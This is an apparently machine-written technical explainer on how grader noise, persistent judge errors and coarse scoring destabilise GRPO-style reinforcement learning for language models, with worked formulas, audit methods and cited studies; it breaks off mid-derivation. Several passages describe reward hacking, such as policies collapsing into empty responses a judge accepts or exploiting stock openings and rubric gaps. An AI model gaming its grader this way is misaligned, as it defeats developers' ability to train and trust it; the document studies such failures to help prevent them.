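# Grader noise and coarse scoring in reinforcement learning: how training amplifies them and how to measure the instability

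## Graders, rewards and group-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores. The model attempts a task, something scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers apply it to language models that can already write, to improve them at mathematics, programming or answering people's questions. The method needs no worked answers to copy, but it needs many scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which comes to more than five million scores. People cannot score responses that quickly, so a program or another model does it.

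A grader is whatever turns a response into a score, and the policy is the model being trained. Each response has a true reward, the score it deserves by the designer's standard, and an observed reward, the score the grader gives it. Training uses only the observed reward, so the policy also learns from any grading errors. The algorithm can amplify a small error into an update in the wrong direction or, in bad cases, a collapse, which is a large and lasting fall in true reward.

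### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which needs a second model about as large as the policy to predict how well a response should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory the second model would take.

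OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, has a convenient example. The policy answers questions about the security rules of a fictional firm, Copernicus. The grader is a language model whose instructions describe five levels of quality (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and include sample answers with their proper scores. Suppose the prompt asks whether Copernicus complies with GDPR, the European data-protection law, and the policy produces eight responses that resemble OpenAI's samples in these numbers:

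| Response, in short | Number | Grade | Grade minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, and offers documents on its security portal | 2 | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.22 |
| Complies (no mention of documents) | 2 | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.41 |
| May comply, but offers no documents | 3 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.41 |
| Does not comply | 1 | 0.00 | −0.625 | −2.04 |

The eight grades add up to 5, so their mean is 0.625. A response's advantage is its distance above or below that mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's grades, here 0.306:

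advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then updates the policy by applying each response's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or part of one). This raises the probability of the four responses above the mean and lowers that of the four below. A larger advantage produces a larger change, though a clipping rule limits what one update can gain by changing a probability a lot. The updated policy answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

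The formula does not depend on how good the responses are in absolute terms, so eight very poor answers still produce an update if their grades differ. If all eight get the same grade, every advantage is zero and there is no update, however many of the answers are wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). Such uniform groups are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems to calculate that a right-or-wrong checker would give every answer the same grade in 44% of groups of eight.

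Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that stops after the subtraction:

advantage = reward − group mean

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it changes little within the group but alters how much one prompt counts relative to another. With pass-or-fail grades, if k of G responses pass, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. A group with four passes out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles its advantages. With one pass out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples them, and the passing response gets an advantage of 2.65 instead of the 0.875 given by the mean-centred formula. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dividing by a small standard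 deviation can make updates unstable. This is a problem when the spread consists mostly of grading error. But the division may also help. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a small model trained with it reached 58.3% on a set of MATH problems, against 54.1% without it, averaged over three runs each.

The full GRPO objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 when the policy has doubled the token's probability and 1.40 when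 it has multiplied it by ten. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight in the objective. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001, and its developers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues explain that a grader trained on the reference model's responses is accurate on similar responses, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. They drop the penalty for rule-based graders, which are not trained and which, they argue, have no such region for the policy to leave. The penalty resists movement away from the reference model whether the policy is improving or drifting toward answers the grader overrates.

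### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. DeepSeek required its model to put the answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could find it. For programming problems, the grader compiled the model's code and ran unit tests on it.

Most writing has no answer key to grade it against. One substitute is a reward model, a neural network that learns to score responses from examples of better and worse ones. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, after another language model had judged each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek avoided using reward models to grade reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during long training runs, a failure called reward hacking.

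The other substitute is a language-model judge, which reads the response and marks it according to written instructions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gave the judge a separate checklist for each prompt and used the result as the reward in GRPO. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. For example, if the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for stating the dose, a response that the judge credits with only the first two scores 0.8.

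A grader that passes or fails a response, or a single criterion, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader rewards, such as a faulty program that passes every test. A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a checker that compares strings and treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They also note that the definitions depend on what the designer wanted. If the true reward requires valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through a mistake is a false positive, and a grader that checks only the answer will regularly reward such responses.

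The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the policy solves a hard prompt 5% of the time and the false-positive rate is 10%, then out of 100 responses the grader rewards nine or ten wrong ones and at most five correct ones.

### Three faults in one grade

One response in OpenAI's example reads "Yes, Copernicus follows GDPR standards." Under the firm's rubric, it should score 0.75 because it is correct but leaves out the compliance documents.

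Call noise is the variation in score when the same grader scores the same response more than once. For example, a judge might give a response 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.75 again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a judge's verdict can change with those words. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

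Now suppose the judge overlooks the missing documents and gives the response 1.0 on every call. This is a persistent error, and a hundred repetitions would not reveal it. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a stark case of it in two small judges that graded 300 responses three times each. One repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the responses and the other for 92.3%, yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. (The responses came from a very weak model and the judges were small too, so stronger judges may well do better.)

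A grader can give identical scores on exact repeats and still change its score when the same content is reworded. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, graded travel plans with three judges, all set to choose their most probable output rather than sample at random. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, showed no variation over five exact repeats, but its scores changed when the researchers reordered or rephrased a plan without changing its content. The other two judges' scores varied even on exact repeats, so switching off random sampling had not removed their call noise.

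The last fault, coarse scoring, can occur even when every grade is correct. Suppose the judge reports only pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5. The short answer and the better one that mentions the documents both pass, so their grades don't show the difference between them. If all eight responses pass, the model learns nothing from the group. OpenAI's *Graders* advises developers to prefer a smooth score, one that changes gradually as answers improve. However, a finer scale also gives call noise more steps to move between.

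### From an unstable grade to an unstable run

"Reward instability" can mean three things, which do not always occur together. Instability in the grade means that a score changes when somebody repeats the grading.

Grading error can reverse the direction in which training pushes a response. If call noise turns one of the two grades of 0.75 in the table into 0.5, the group's mean falls to 0.594 and that response's advantage goes from +0.41 to −0.31. Training then makes a mostly correct answer less likely. The advantage of the other 0.75 answer, which is equally good and whose grade has not changed, rises from +0.41 to +0.51 because the mean has dropped. Zheng and colleagues write the observed gap between a response and its group's mean as the true gap, plus the response's own error, minus the group's average error. Here that is 0.125 − 0.25 + 0.03, or about −0.09, before the division. The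 sign flips because the error is larger than the true gap, and gaps are small among responses of similar quality. *MC-GRPO* (2026) injected such flips deliberately and found that final accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell as their number rose.

Run-level instability means that training runs with the same settings end with very different results, or that the policy collapses. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a pass-or-fail judge in which ten runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Five collapsed, most of them into producing empty responses that the judge accepted. The cause was a false positive that the policy could reliably reproduce, not call noise. Even a grader that always gives the same response the same score can have many false positives.

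People who have used judges for evaluation tend to worry little about grader noise, with some reason. *Evaluation* here means scoring a finished model to see how good it is. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini to grade each of 200 responses per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not to separate models adjacent in the ranking. The responses were fixed before grading began, and scores that came out a little high or low mostly cancelled out in the mean.

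During training, a score that is too high by chance makes a bad answer more likely, and the updated policy then generates the next batch. Much of the random error still cancels over thousands of small updates, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that its main effect is to slow learning. Errors do not cancel when they are tied to a feature of the response that the policy can learn to produce. Each undeserved reward then makes that feature more common, so the grader has to score more of the responses it gets wrong.

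Mahmoud and colleagues measured this during training on medical questions. At regular checks, they took the rubric criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and asked three stronger models whether the responses met them. The share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

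## Measuring a grader's noise before training

How much grading errors disturb training depends on their size relative to the real differences among responses to the same prompt. A developer can measure both before the run starts:

1. Draw prompts at random from the training set and have the starting policy answer each one as many times as it will in training, for example eight.
2. Grade every response at least twice, in separate calls, with the settings that training will use.
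3. Split the variance of the scores for each prompt into a part due to differences between responses and a part due to repeating the call.
4. Have a trusted grader (a more accurate and usually costlier one, such as a human expert) score a subset. This catches persistent errors.

The responses should come from the policy, because any grader looks more reliable when the responses differ widely in quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed this with a simulated judge whose error rate was fixed at 4.72% of checklist items. Widening only the spread in quality among the responses raised KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, from 0.007 to 0.679. We therefore learn little about how well a grader will rank eight similar answers by testing it on a mix of excellent and terrible ones.

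### Splitting the variance

Suppose the policy gives k responses to a prompt and the grader scores each of them n times. The one-way random-effects model treats every score as a sum of three terms:

score = prompt average + response's deviation + call error

Two quantities, called mean squares, are enough to estimate the variances of the last two terms:

within = sum of (score − response's mean)² / (k(n − 1))

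between = n × sum of (response's mean − prompt's mean)² / (k − 1)

The first sum runs over all the scores and the second over the k responses. Then:

call variance = within

between-response variance = (between − within) / n

reliability = between-response variance / (between-response variance + call variance)

The subtraction corrects for call noise, which makes the responses' mean scores differ slightly even when the responses are equally good. The result for a single prompt can be negative by chance, so it is better to average the mean squares over all prompts before subtracting.

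If the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 2 on a 10-point scale, and call noise has a standard deviation of 1, the variances are 4 and 1 and reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the grader scores each response 16 times, the within mean square averages 1 and the between mean square averages 16 × 4 + 1 = 65. The formula then recovers the true-quality variance as (65 − 1)/16 = 4.

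The same grader becomes less reliable as the responses become more alike, even if its call noise stays the same. Reliability falls to 0.5 when the quality spread drops from 2 to 1, and to 0.2 when the spread drops to 0.5. An audit should therefore report the standard deviations of quality and call noise as well as their ratio.

Adding prompts improves the estimate of between-response variance more than grading each response more times. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, 100 prompts with eight responses each and two grades per response (1,600 calls) give an estimate with a standard error of about 6%. Sixteen grades per response would take 12,800 calls and reduce the standard error only to about 5.4%. The extra grades are useful on a small subset of responses, where they show whether the noise is spread evenly or comes from a few responses whose scores jump between extremes.

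The example assumes that the grader makes no persistent errors. Such errors would add to the between-response variance, where they look like real differences in quality. If they also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to quality, repeat grading gives a reliability of 5/6, or 0.83, but real quality accounts for only 4/6 of the variance, or 0.67. A grader that gave each response an arbitrary score and repeated that score on every call would have a reliability of 1.0.

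### Why the split must stay within a prompt

If a judge adds one point to the score of all eight responses in a group, the group's mean also rises by one point, so under Zheng and colleagues' formula no advantage changes. A developer can therefore ignore leniency that applies equally to a whole group, unless it makes scores bunch at the end of the scale.

Differences between prompts cancel in the same way, but many published reliability figures include them. Suppose the prompts in the worked example also differ in average score, with a standard deviation of 3. Reliability computed over all responses together would be (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1), or 0.93, but the reliability that matters for training would still be 0.8.

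*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is one of the larger repeat-grading studies, and its reliability figures are across-question. Two small OpenAI judges scored two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times on a 10-point scale. Reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 44.7% of the variance in scores was call noise. That noise had a standard deviation of only 0.60 points, less than in the worked example, but reliability was still lower because nearly all the answers were good. Average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, and the between-question standard deviation implied by these figures is only about 0.67 points. The study's design doesn't show whether eight answers to a single question would differ by more or less than that.

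The noise also varied between questions. When the judges had to pick the better of the two answers, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. But GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the 29 questions, while more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority on each of another eight. An average over prompts can therefore hide a minority on which the grader is close to guessing.

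Answer checkers' errors also cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 among checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a badly formatted reference answer makes the checker reject every correct response, all responses in the group get the same score, which wastes the prompt but does not push the policy in a wrong direction.

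### Agreement statistics and their blind spots

Papers on judges often report a measure of agreement instead of the two variances. Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how consistently repeated gradings put the responses in the same order. Suppose a grader scores M responses in N rounds. Add up each response's ranks over the rounds, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. Then, leaving aside a correction for tied scores:

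W = 12S / (N²(M³ − M))

W is 1 if every round produces the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ignores the size of score differences, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking has the same effect whether their scores differ by a tenth of a point or by eight points. W also falls when the responses are equally good, even if the grader is precise. If eight responses all deserve the same score and the call noise is a hundredth of a point, that noise alone determines every ranking and W is near 0.

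*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) used W in an audit that followed the first two steps above, before proposing a new way to compute advantages from noisy scores. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad set of user requests, eight times each. A larger Qwen model then graded each response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words). The median W was 0.614, with a long tail of prompts far below that.

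The standard deviation of the 16 grades for one response reached about 4.5. That is roughly the maximum for the grading scale, and it occurs only when about half the grades are at each end. Responses with such split grades are worth reading by hand, since a rubric that allows two interpretations could cause the split.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that a grader needs a W of at least 0.9 for stable training, which would be a strict standard. The grader in the worked example, with a reliability of 0.8, would have an average W of about 0.74 in groups of eight graded 16 times, assuming bell-shaped scores without ties. On the same assumptions, a W of 0.614 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.67, and a W of 0.9 to a reliability of about 0.95.

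There are two further reasons not to treat 0.9 as a pass mark. First, the audit's average scores depended much more on the prompt than on the individual response, so part of the low W may come from groups of similar responses. Second, ordinary GRPO still worked with this grader, as the trained policy had a length-corrected win rate of 57% against its untrained version when a different model judged them.

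The intraclass correlation avoids some of W's problems because it uses the scores themselves. In its one-way form it is the reliability ratio given above, so it also depends on the spread of the responses and misses persistent errors. Some versions measure the reliability of the average of several grades, which is easy to overlook. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to an astrodynamics problem five times each. The correlation was 0.748 for a single grade (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.87) and 0.937 for the average of five. The single-grade figure is the one that applies to a training run that grades each response once.

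Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied a fixed cut-off to a related ratio. They changed the judge's instructions slightly (a typo, extra line breaks, a synonym) and fitted a statistical model that separates the quality of each sample from the effect of the wording. They treat a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a low one as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this ratio also changes with the samples, and the results of Choi and colleagues support that objection. All seven of their judges had reliabilities between 0.83 and 0.93 when grading the relevance of summaries, but between 0.34 and 0.53 when grading whether a line of dialogue was understandable. Most of the dialogue was probably understandable, so the two-level scale left little variance to measure. That is more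 likely than all seven models being able to judge relevance but not understandability.

Pass-or-fail verdicts allow a simpler measure, called repeated-call agreement. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide five times whether a response met a criterion, then counted how many of the ten pairs of verdicts matched. A judge that passes everything gets 100%, and one that passes responses at random 90% of the time gets 82%. *Rating Roulette* used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, three judges had alphas between 0.27 and 0.56, below the 0.8 that researchers usually want.

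Zhang and colleagues also measured robustness to changes in the grading instructions. They told the judge to be conservative, neutral or permissive and counted the verdicts that stayed the same under all three. This score is hard to interpret because a judge that ignored its instructions would get a perfect one, and a borderline response arguably should pass under one rule and fail under another. The two wordings in Yagubyan's study were meant to be equivalent, so its result is easier to interpret. The preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases.

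None of these measures reliably predicts which judge will train the best policy. When Zhang and colleagues compared three output formats, judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but they produced the best policy in 3 of 16 settings. Judges that gave a verdict followed by a written critique produced the best policy in 12.

Robustness tests, which check whether harmless edits change a grade, need unedited copies as a control. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, alters responses in ways that should not affect their grade, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, and also resubmits exact copies. Four judges graded student essays from 1 to 6 and matched the expected score for 60% of the paraphrased essays, but for only 35% to 53% of those with altered spacing or indentation. Dev and colleagues conclude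 that formatting affects judges more than wording does. However, the judges matched the expected score for only 37.5% of the exact copies, so random variation between calls or plain inaccuracy could explain most of the apparent effect of formatting. Each test also used just ten essays.

### Noise that repetition cannot show

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge choose its most probable output each time. In Yagubyan's study, this cut the rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The scores look steadier, but the judge's errors may remain.

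Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated a judge's randomness across identical calls from its sensitivity to how the instructions are worded. They had a Qwen judge compare pairs of responses under 48 wordings of the instructions, in both presentation orders, with four calls for each combination. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls would disagree fell from 35% to less than 1%. On the same scale, the variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

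For example, suppose a judge prefers response A to response B 60% of the time under one wording of its instructions and 40% of the time under another. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses A under the first wording and B under the second. The choice no longer varies from call to call, but it now depends entirely on an arbitrary detail of the instructions, so call noise has become persistent error.

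Feng and colleagues also found that simply comparing the observed verdict frequencies under different wordings would not have shown the change. Call noise inflates the differences between those frequencies, and in their data the fall in call noise offset the rise in dependence on wording, so the uncorrected figure was 0.0546 at both temperatures. They removed the inflation by comparing only separate calls with one another, for the same reason that the variance formula above subtracts the within mean square.

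Caching has a similar effect. A cache stores a grade and returns it when the same response comes up again, so an audit that leaves it on will measure no call noise. In the worked example, reliability would appear to be 1 even though the stored scores are off by about a point.

To expose errors that repeat whenever the same response is regraded, a developer can turn off the cache and vary details that should not matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the response. It makes sense to subtract each version's average score over the group before computing the variance, because a wording that lowers all eight scores equally leaves the responses' advantages unchanged. The remaining variation counts as part of the grader's error. Feng and colleagues studied pairwise choices, so the effect may not be the same size for a judge that scores one response at a time.

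### Comparing a subset with trusted labels

Rewording exposes only the persistent errors that depend on wording. If a judge gives credit for a false medical claim however it is phrased, only a check against a more reliable source will reveal the error.

For scores on a scale, the developer should again compare only responses to the same prompt. Averaging each response's repeated grades removes most of the call noise. The developer then subtracts the prompt's mean from both these averages and the trusted scores. The remaining differences between the two sets are mostly persistent errors that can alter advantages. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) instead compared judges with expert graders by mean absolute error, the average distance between the two scores. That measure suits evaluation, but it penalises a judge that scores every response one point too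 high, which would do little harm in GRPO.

Trusted labels can come from models as well as people. Zhang and colleagues collected responses during training and labeled each one by the majority verdict of three stronger models. This is inexpensive, but strong models can make the same mistakes as each other, so some human checks are still useful.

For pass-or-fail grading, the labels give the false-positive and false-negative rates. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response shrinks from 1 to

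J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, except for the last row, which Zhu measured. (MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems.)

| Grader | Material | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
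| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Correct and artificially corrupted responses | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Checklist items for science answers | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.90 |

The first and last graders have almost the same J, but the rule mostly withholds reward from correct answers, while Haiku mostly gives credit for points the answer does not contain. If the policy can learn to trigger Haiku's kind of error, a J of 0.90 makes the grader look safer than it is.

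Rule-based checkers tend to reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where the same answer can take more forms. The rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

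When unit tests err, they usually accept wrong programs because they leave cases uncovered. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 15.3% of a model's programs passed the original tests but failed a more thorough set, although inspection suggested that only about half of these were wrong. When language models wrote extra tests to fill such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

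An overall error rate can also hide problems that are easy to fix. In Zhu's data, 5 of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove almost 30% of the errors. An audit should also count unusable outputs, because training has to assign those responses some reward. Haiku's output could not be parsed for 30 of 210 answers, all to the same three questions.

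The subset must contain enough wrong responses to measure false positives. Even if a grader rejects all of 100 wrong responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The uncertainty is much larger with small samples. In the RAND harness, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 5 of 16 records of AI agents' work that had been edited to violate the rubric, a false-positive rate of 31% with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 59%.

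### Error rates change with the policy

Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of responses, whereas a policy's responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong responses from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. The grader also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These figures compare different models rather than stages of one training run, but the medical grader that Mahmoud and colleagues followed during training also became less accurate on newly credited criteria.

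Before training, the policy has not yet produced the responses it will give later in training, so a developer can audit the grader on a stronger model's responses instead. The developer can then repeat the audit on the policy's own responses once training is under way.

Some errors will not appear in either sample because no sensible model initially writes the responses that trigger them. For example, a judge can accept a response that contains no answer, only a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted such responses about 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B about 67%, GPT-4o roughly 15% and o1 6%. These are older models, but submitting an empty response, a lone colon and a few stock openings to any judge takes a few minutes and shows whether it rewards any of them.

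## How one policy update magnifies grader noise

In the worked example, the grader's call noise has a standard deviation of 1. Its reliability is 0.8 when the quality spread is 2, but only 0.2 when the spread is 0.5. Training can narrow the spread in this way, for instance when the policy stops giving its worst answers. Most of each advantage is then random error, and standard GRPO gives each error twice as much weight as it did early in training.

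### Where the multiplier comes from

Li, Zhang and colleagues derive this effect in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). They treat each observed reward as the response's true quality plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variances add:

observed variance = quality variance + noise variance

Subtracting the group's mean leaves both kinds of variation in place. Standard GRPO then divides by the observed standard deviation, so the squared advantages in every group average 1. The part of that 1 that comes from quality is the grader's reliability, and the rest is noise:

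1 = quality variance / observed variance + noise variance / observed variance

When quality differences shrink, noise fills the gap:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of call noise | 1 | 1 |
| Observed standard deviation | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Multiplier (1 / observed standard deviation) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Quality part of the advantage (standard deviation) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
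| Noise part of the advantage (standard deviation) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |

These are typical values. In a real group of eight, the observed standard deviation varies by about a quarter either way, and groups whose scores happen to be close together get a larger multiplier.

For a given grader, the multiplier has an upper limit. If all the responses were equally good, the observed standard deviation would be 1, and so would the multiplier. A more precise grader would not make the advantages in such a group any smaller, because reducing the call noise to 0.01 would raise the multiplier to about 100.

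Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured a similar decline in reliability in a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. The model's software calls failed or misbehaved at random 25% of the time. To separate luck from the model's own choices, Sakib ran the model eight times under each of eight fixed patterns of faults. At the start of training, the pattern of faults explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward on the same task. After 100 training steps, it explained 44% to 53%, although the fault rate had not changed. Random tool faults enter the advantages in the same way as grading errors.

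### Which prompts get the weight

The division changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. Within a group, it scales every advantage by the same factor, so the advantages keep their signs and their ratio of quality to noise.

Suppose a batch contains two prompts, one with a quality spread of 2 and the other with a quality spread of 0.5, and call noise is 1 for both. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the squared advantages average 5 for the first prompt and 1.25 for the second. The second prompt supplies 20% of the total, and noise makes up 2/6.25, or 32%, of it. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, each prompt supplies half of the total and noise makes up 50%. Noise's share rises because the division shifts weight from the first prompt to the second, where the score differences are mostly noise.

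### How often an advantage has the wrong sign

Zheng and colleagues calculate how often a noisy grade still pushes a response in the right direction. If the grading errors for G responses are independent and have variance σ², the error in the difference between a response's grade and the group's mean has variance σ²(1 − 1/G). This is slightly below σ² because the response's own error is also part of the mean.

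If the errors are bell-shaped, a response whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group's mean gets a positive advantage with probability

P = Φ((quality standard deviation / noise standard deviation) / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In a large group, the square root is close to 1, so P is Φ(2), or 0.98, early in training and Φ(0.5), or 0.69, late in training. In a group of eight, the late figure is 0.70.

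Zheng and colleagues call this an optimistic estimate because most responses lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation. If quality is bell-shaped too, the probability averaged over all responses is

1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π

which comes to 0.85 early and 0.65 late. Training therefore pushes about one response in three the wrong way in the late group. Most of these are close to average in quality, so each mistake costs less than the proportion suggests.

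The formula also gives the spread in true quality that a group needs. When Zheng and colleagues reworded medium- and high-quality travel plans for eight people, scores for the same plan had a variance of 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged over three judges, which is a standard deviation of 1.05 points. In a large group, true quality would need a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for a plan one standard deviation above the mean to get the right sign 95% of the time. Plans from a policy that already writes decent ones may not vary that much.

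The effect of noise grows gradually as the noise variance passes the quality variance, although Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) say in *Learning to Present* that noise dominates and learning becomes unreliable beyond that point. When the two variances are equal, a response one standard deviation above the mean still gets the right sign about 84% of the time.

Kumar and Arunachalam used groups of only two responses in their own training run, which taught a model to make slide presentations. With two responses, the division turns any difference in reward, whether half a point or a thousandth, into advantages of +1 and −1. They estimate that their overall reward, which runs from 0 to 1, has noise of about 0.03. If two presentations differ in true quality by 0.02, the worse one would get the +1 about 32% of the time.

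### Eight correct answers and one wrongful rejection

With pass-or-fail grading, the quality spread disappears completely once every response in a group is correct. The group should then produce no update. But if the grader rejects correct responses at random with probability q, the group will look mixed unless the grader passes all of them or rejects all of them. Sakib gives the probability of this spurious variance as

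P = 1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

If a grader independently rejects each correct response with probability q, the chance that a group of eight correct responses receives both passing and failing grades is 15% when q is 2%, 34% when q is 5% and 57% when q is 10%. Sakib also trained the back-office model with a grader that rejected 10% of its successes at random. Of the 3,726 groups in which all eight attempts had truly succeeded, 2,080 (55.8%) received both passing and failing grades.

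When the grader rejects one correct response out of eight, the group's mean reward is 0.875. The rejected response gets an advantage of about −2.47, and each of the others gets about +0.35. (Sakib uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Dividing by G, as in OpenAI's example earlier, gives −2.65 and +0.38.) The advantages would be the same if the rejected response were actually wrong, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

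Spurious groups become more common as the policy improves. The table assumes that the policy solves a prompt at the given rate, independently each time, and that the grader rejects 10% of correct responses and never passes a wrong one:

| Solve rate | Groups with eight correct responses | Share of mixed-looking groups that are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 17% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% | 30% |
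| 95% | 66% | 53% |

At a solve rate of 95%, more than half of the groups that produce an update should have produced none. False positives cause the same problem on prompts the policy cannot yet solve. If a grader passes 10% of wrong responses at random, 57% of groups with eight wrong responses will receive mixed grades, and a wrong response that is the only one in its group to pass will get an advantage of +2.47.

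Without the division, the rejected response would get −0.875 and the others +0.125. The squares of these advantages add up to 0.875, compared with 2 for a group with four passes and four failures, so the spurious group counts less than half as much. After the division, the two groups count equally. Random rejections make each update more erratic, but Sakib also shows that they don't bias the mean-centred update, because they reduce the expected reward of every correct response by the same factor.

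### A lower bound on the noise in an update

An update follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the policy's parameters. Each response contributes its advantage multiplied by a vector, s, that points in the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The algorithm averages these contributions over K responses to estimate the gradient it would get from infinitely many.

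Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of instability in agents trained on multi-step tasks, prove that with standard-deviation normalisation the error in this estimate has a minimum size:

mean squared error of gradient ≥ (1/K) × (noise variance / observed variance) × mean of |s|²

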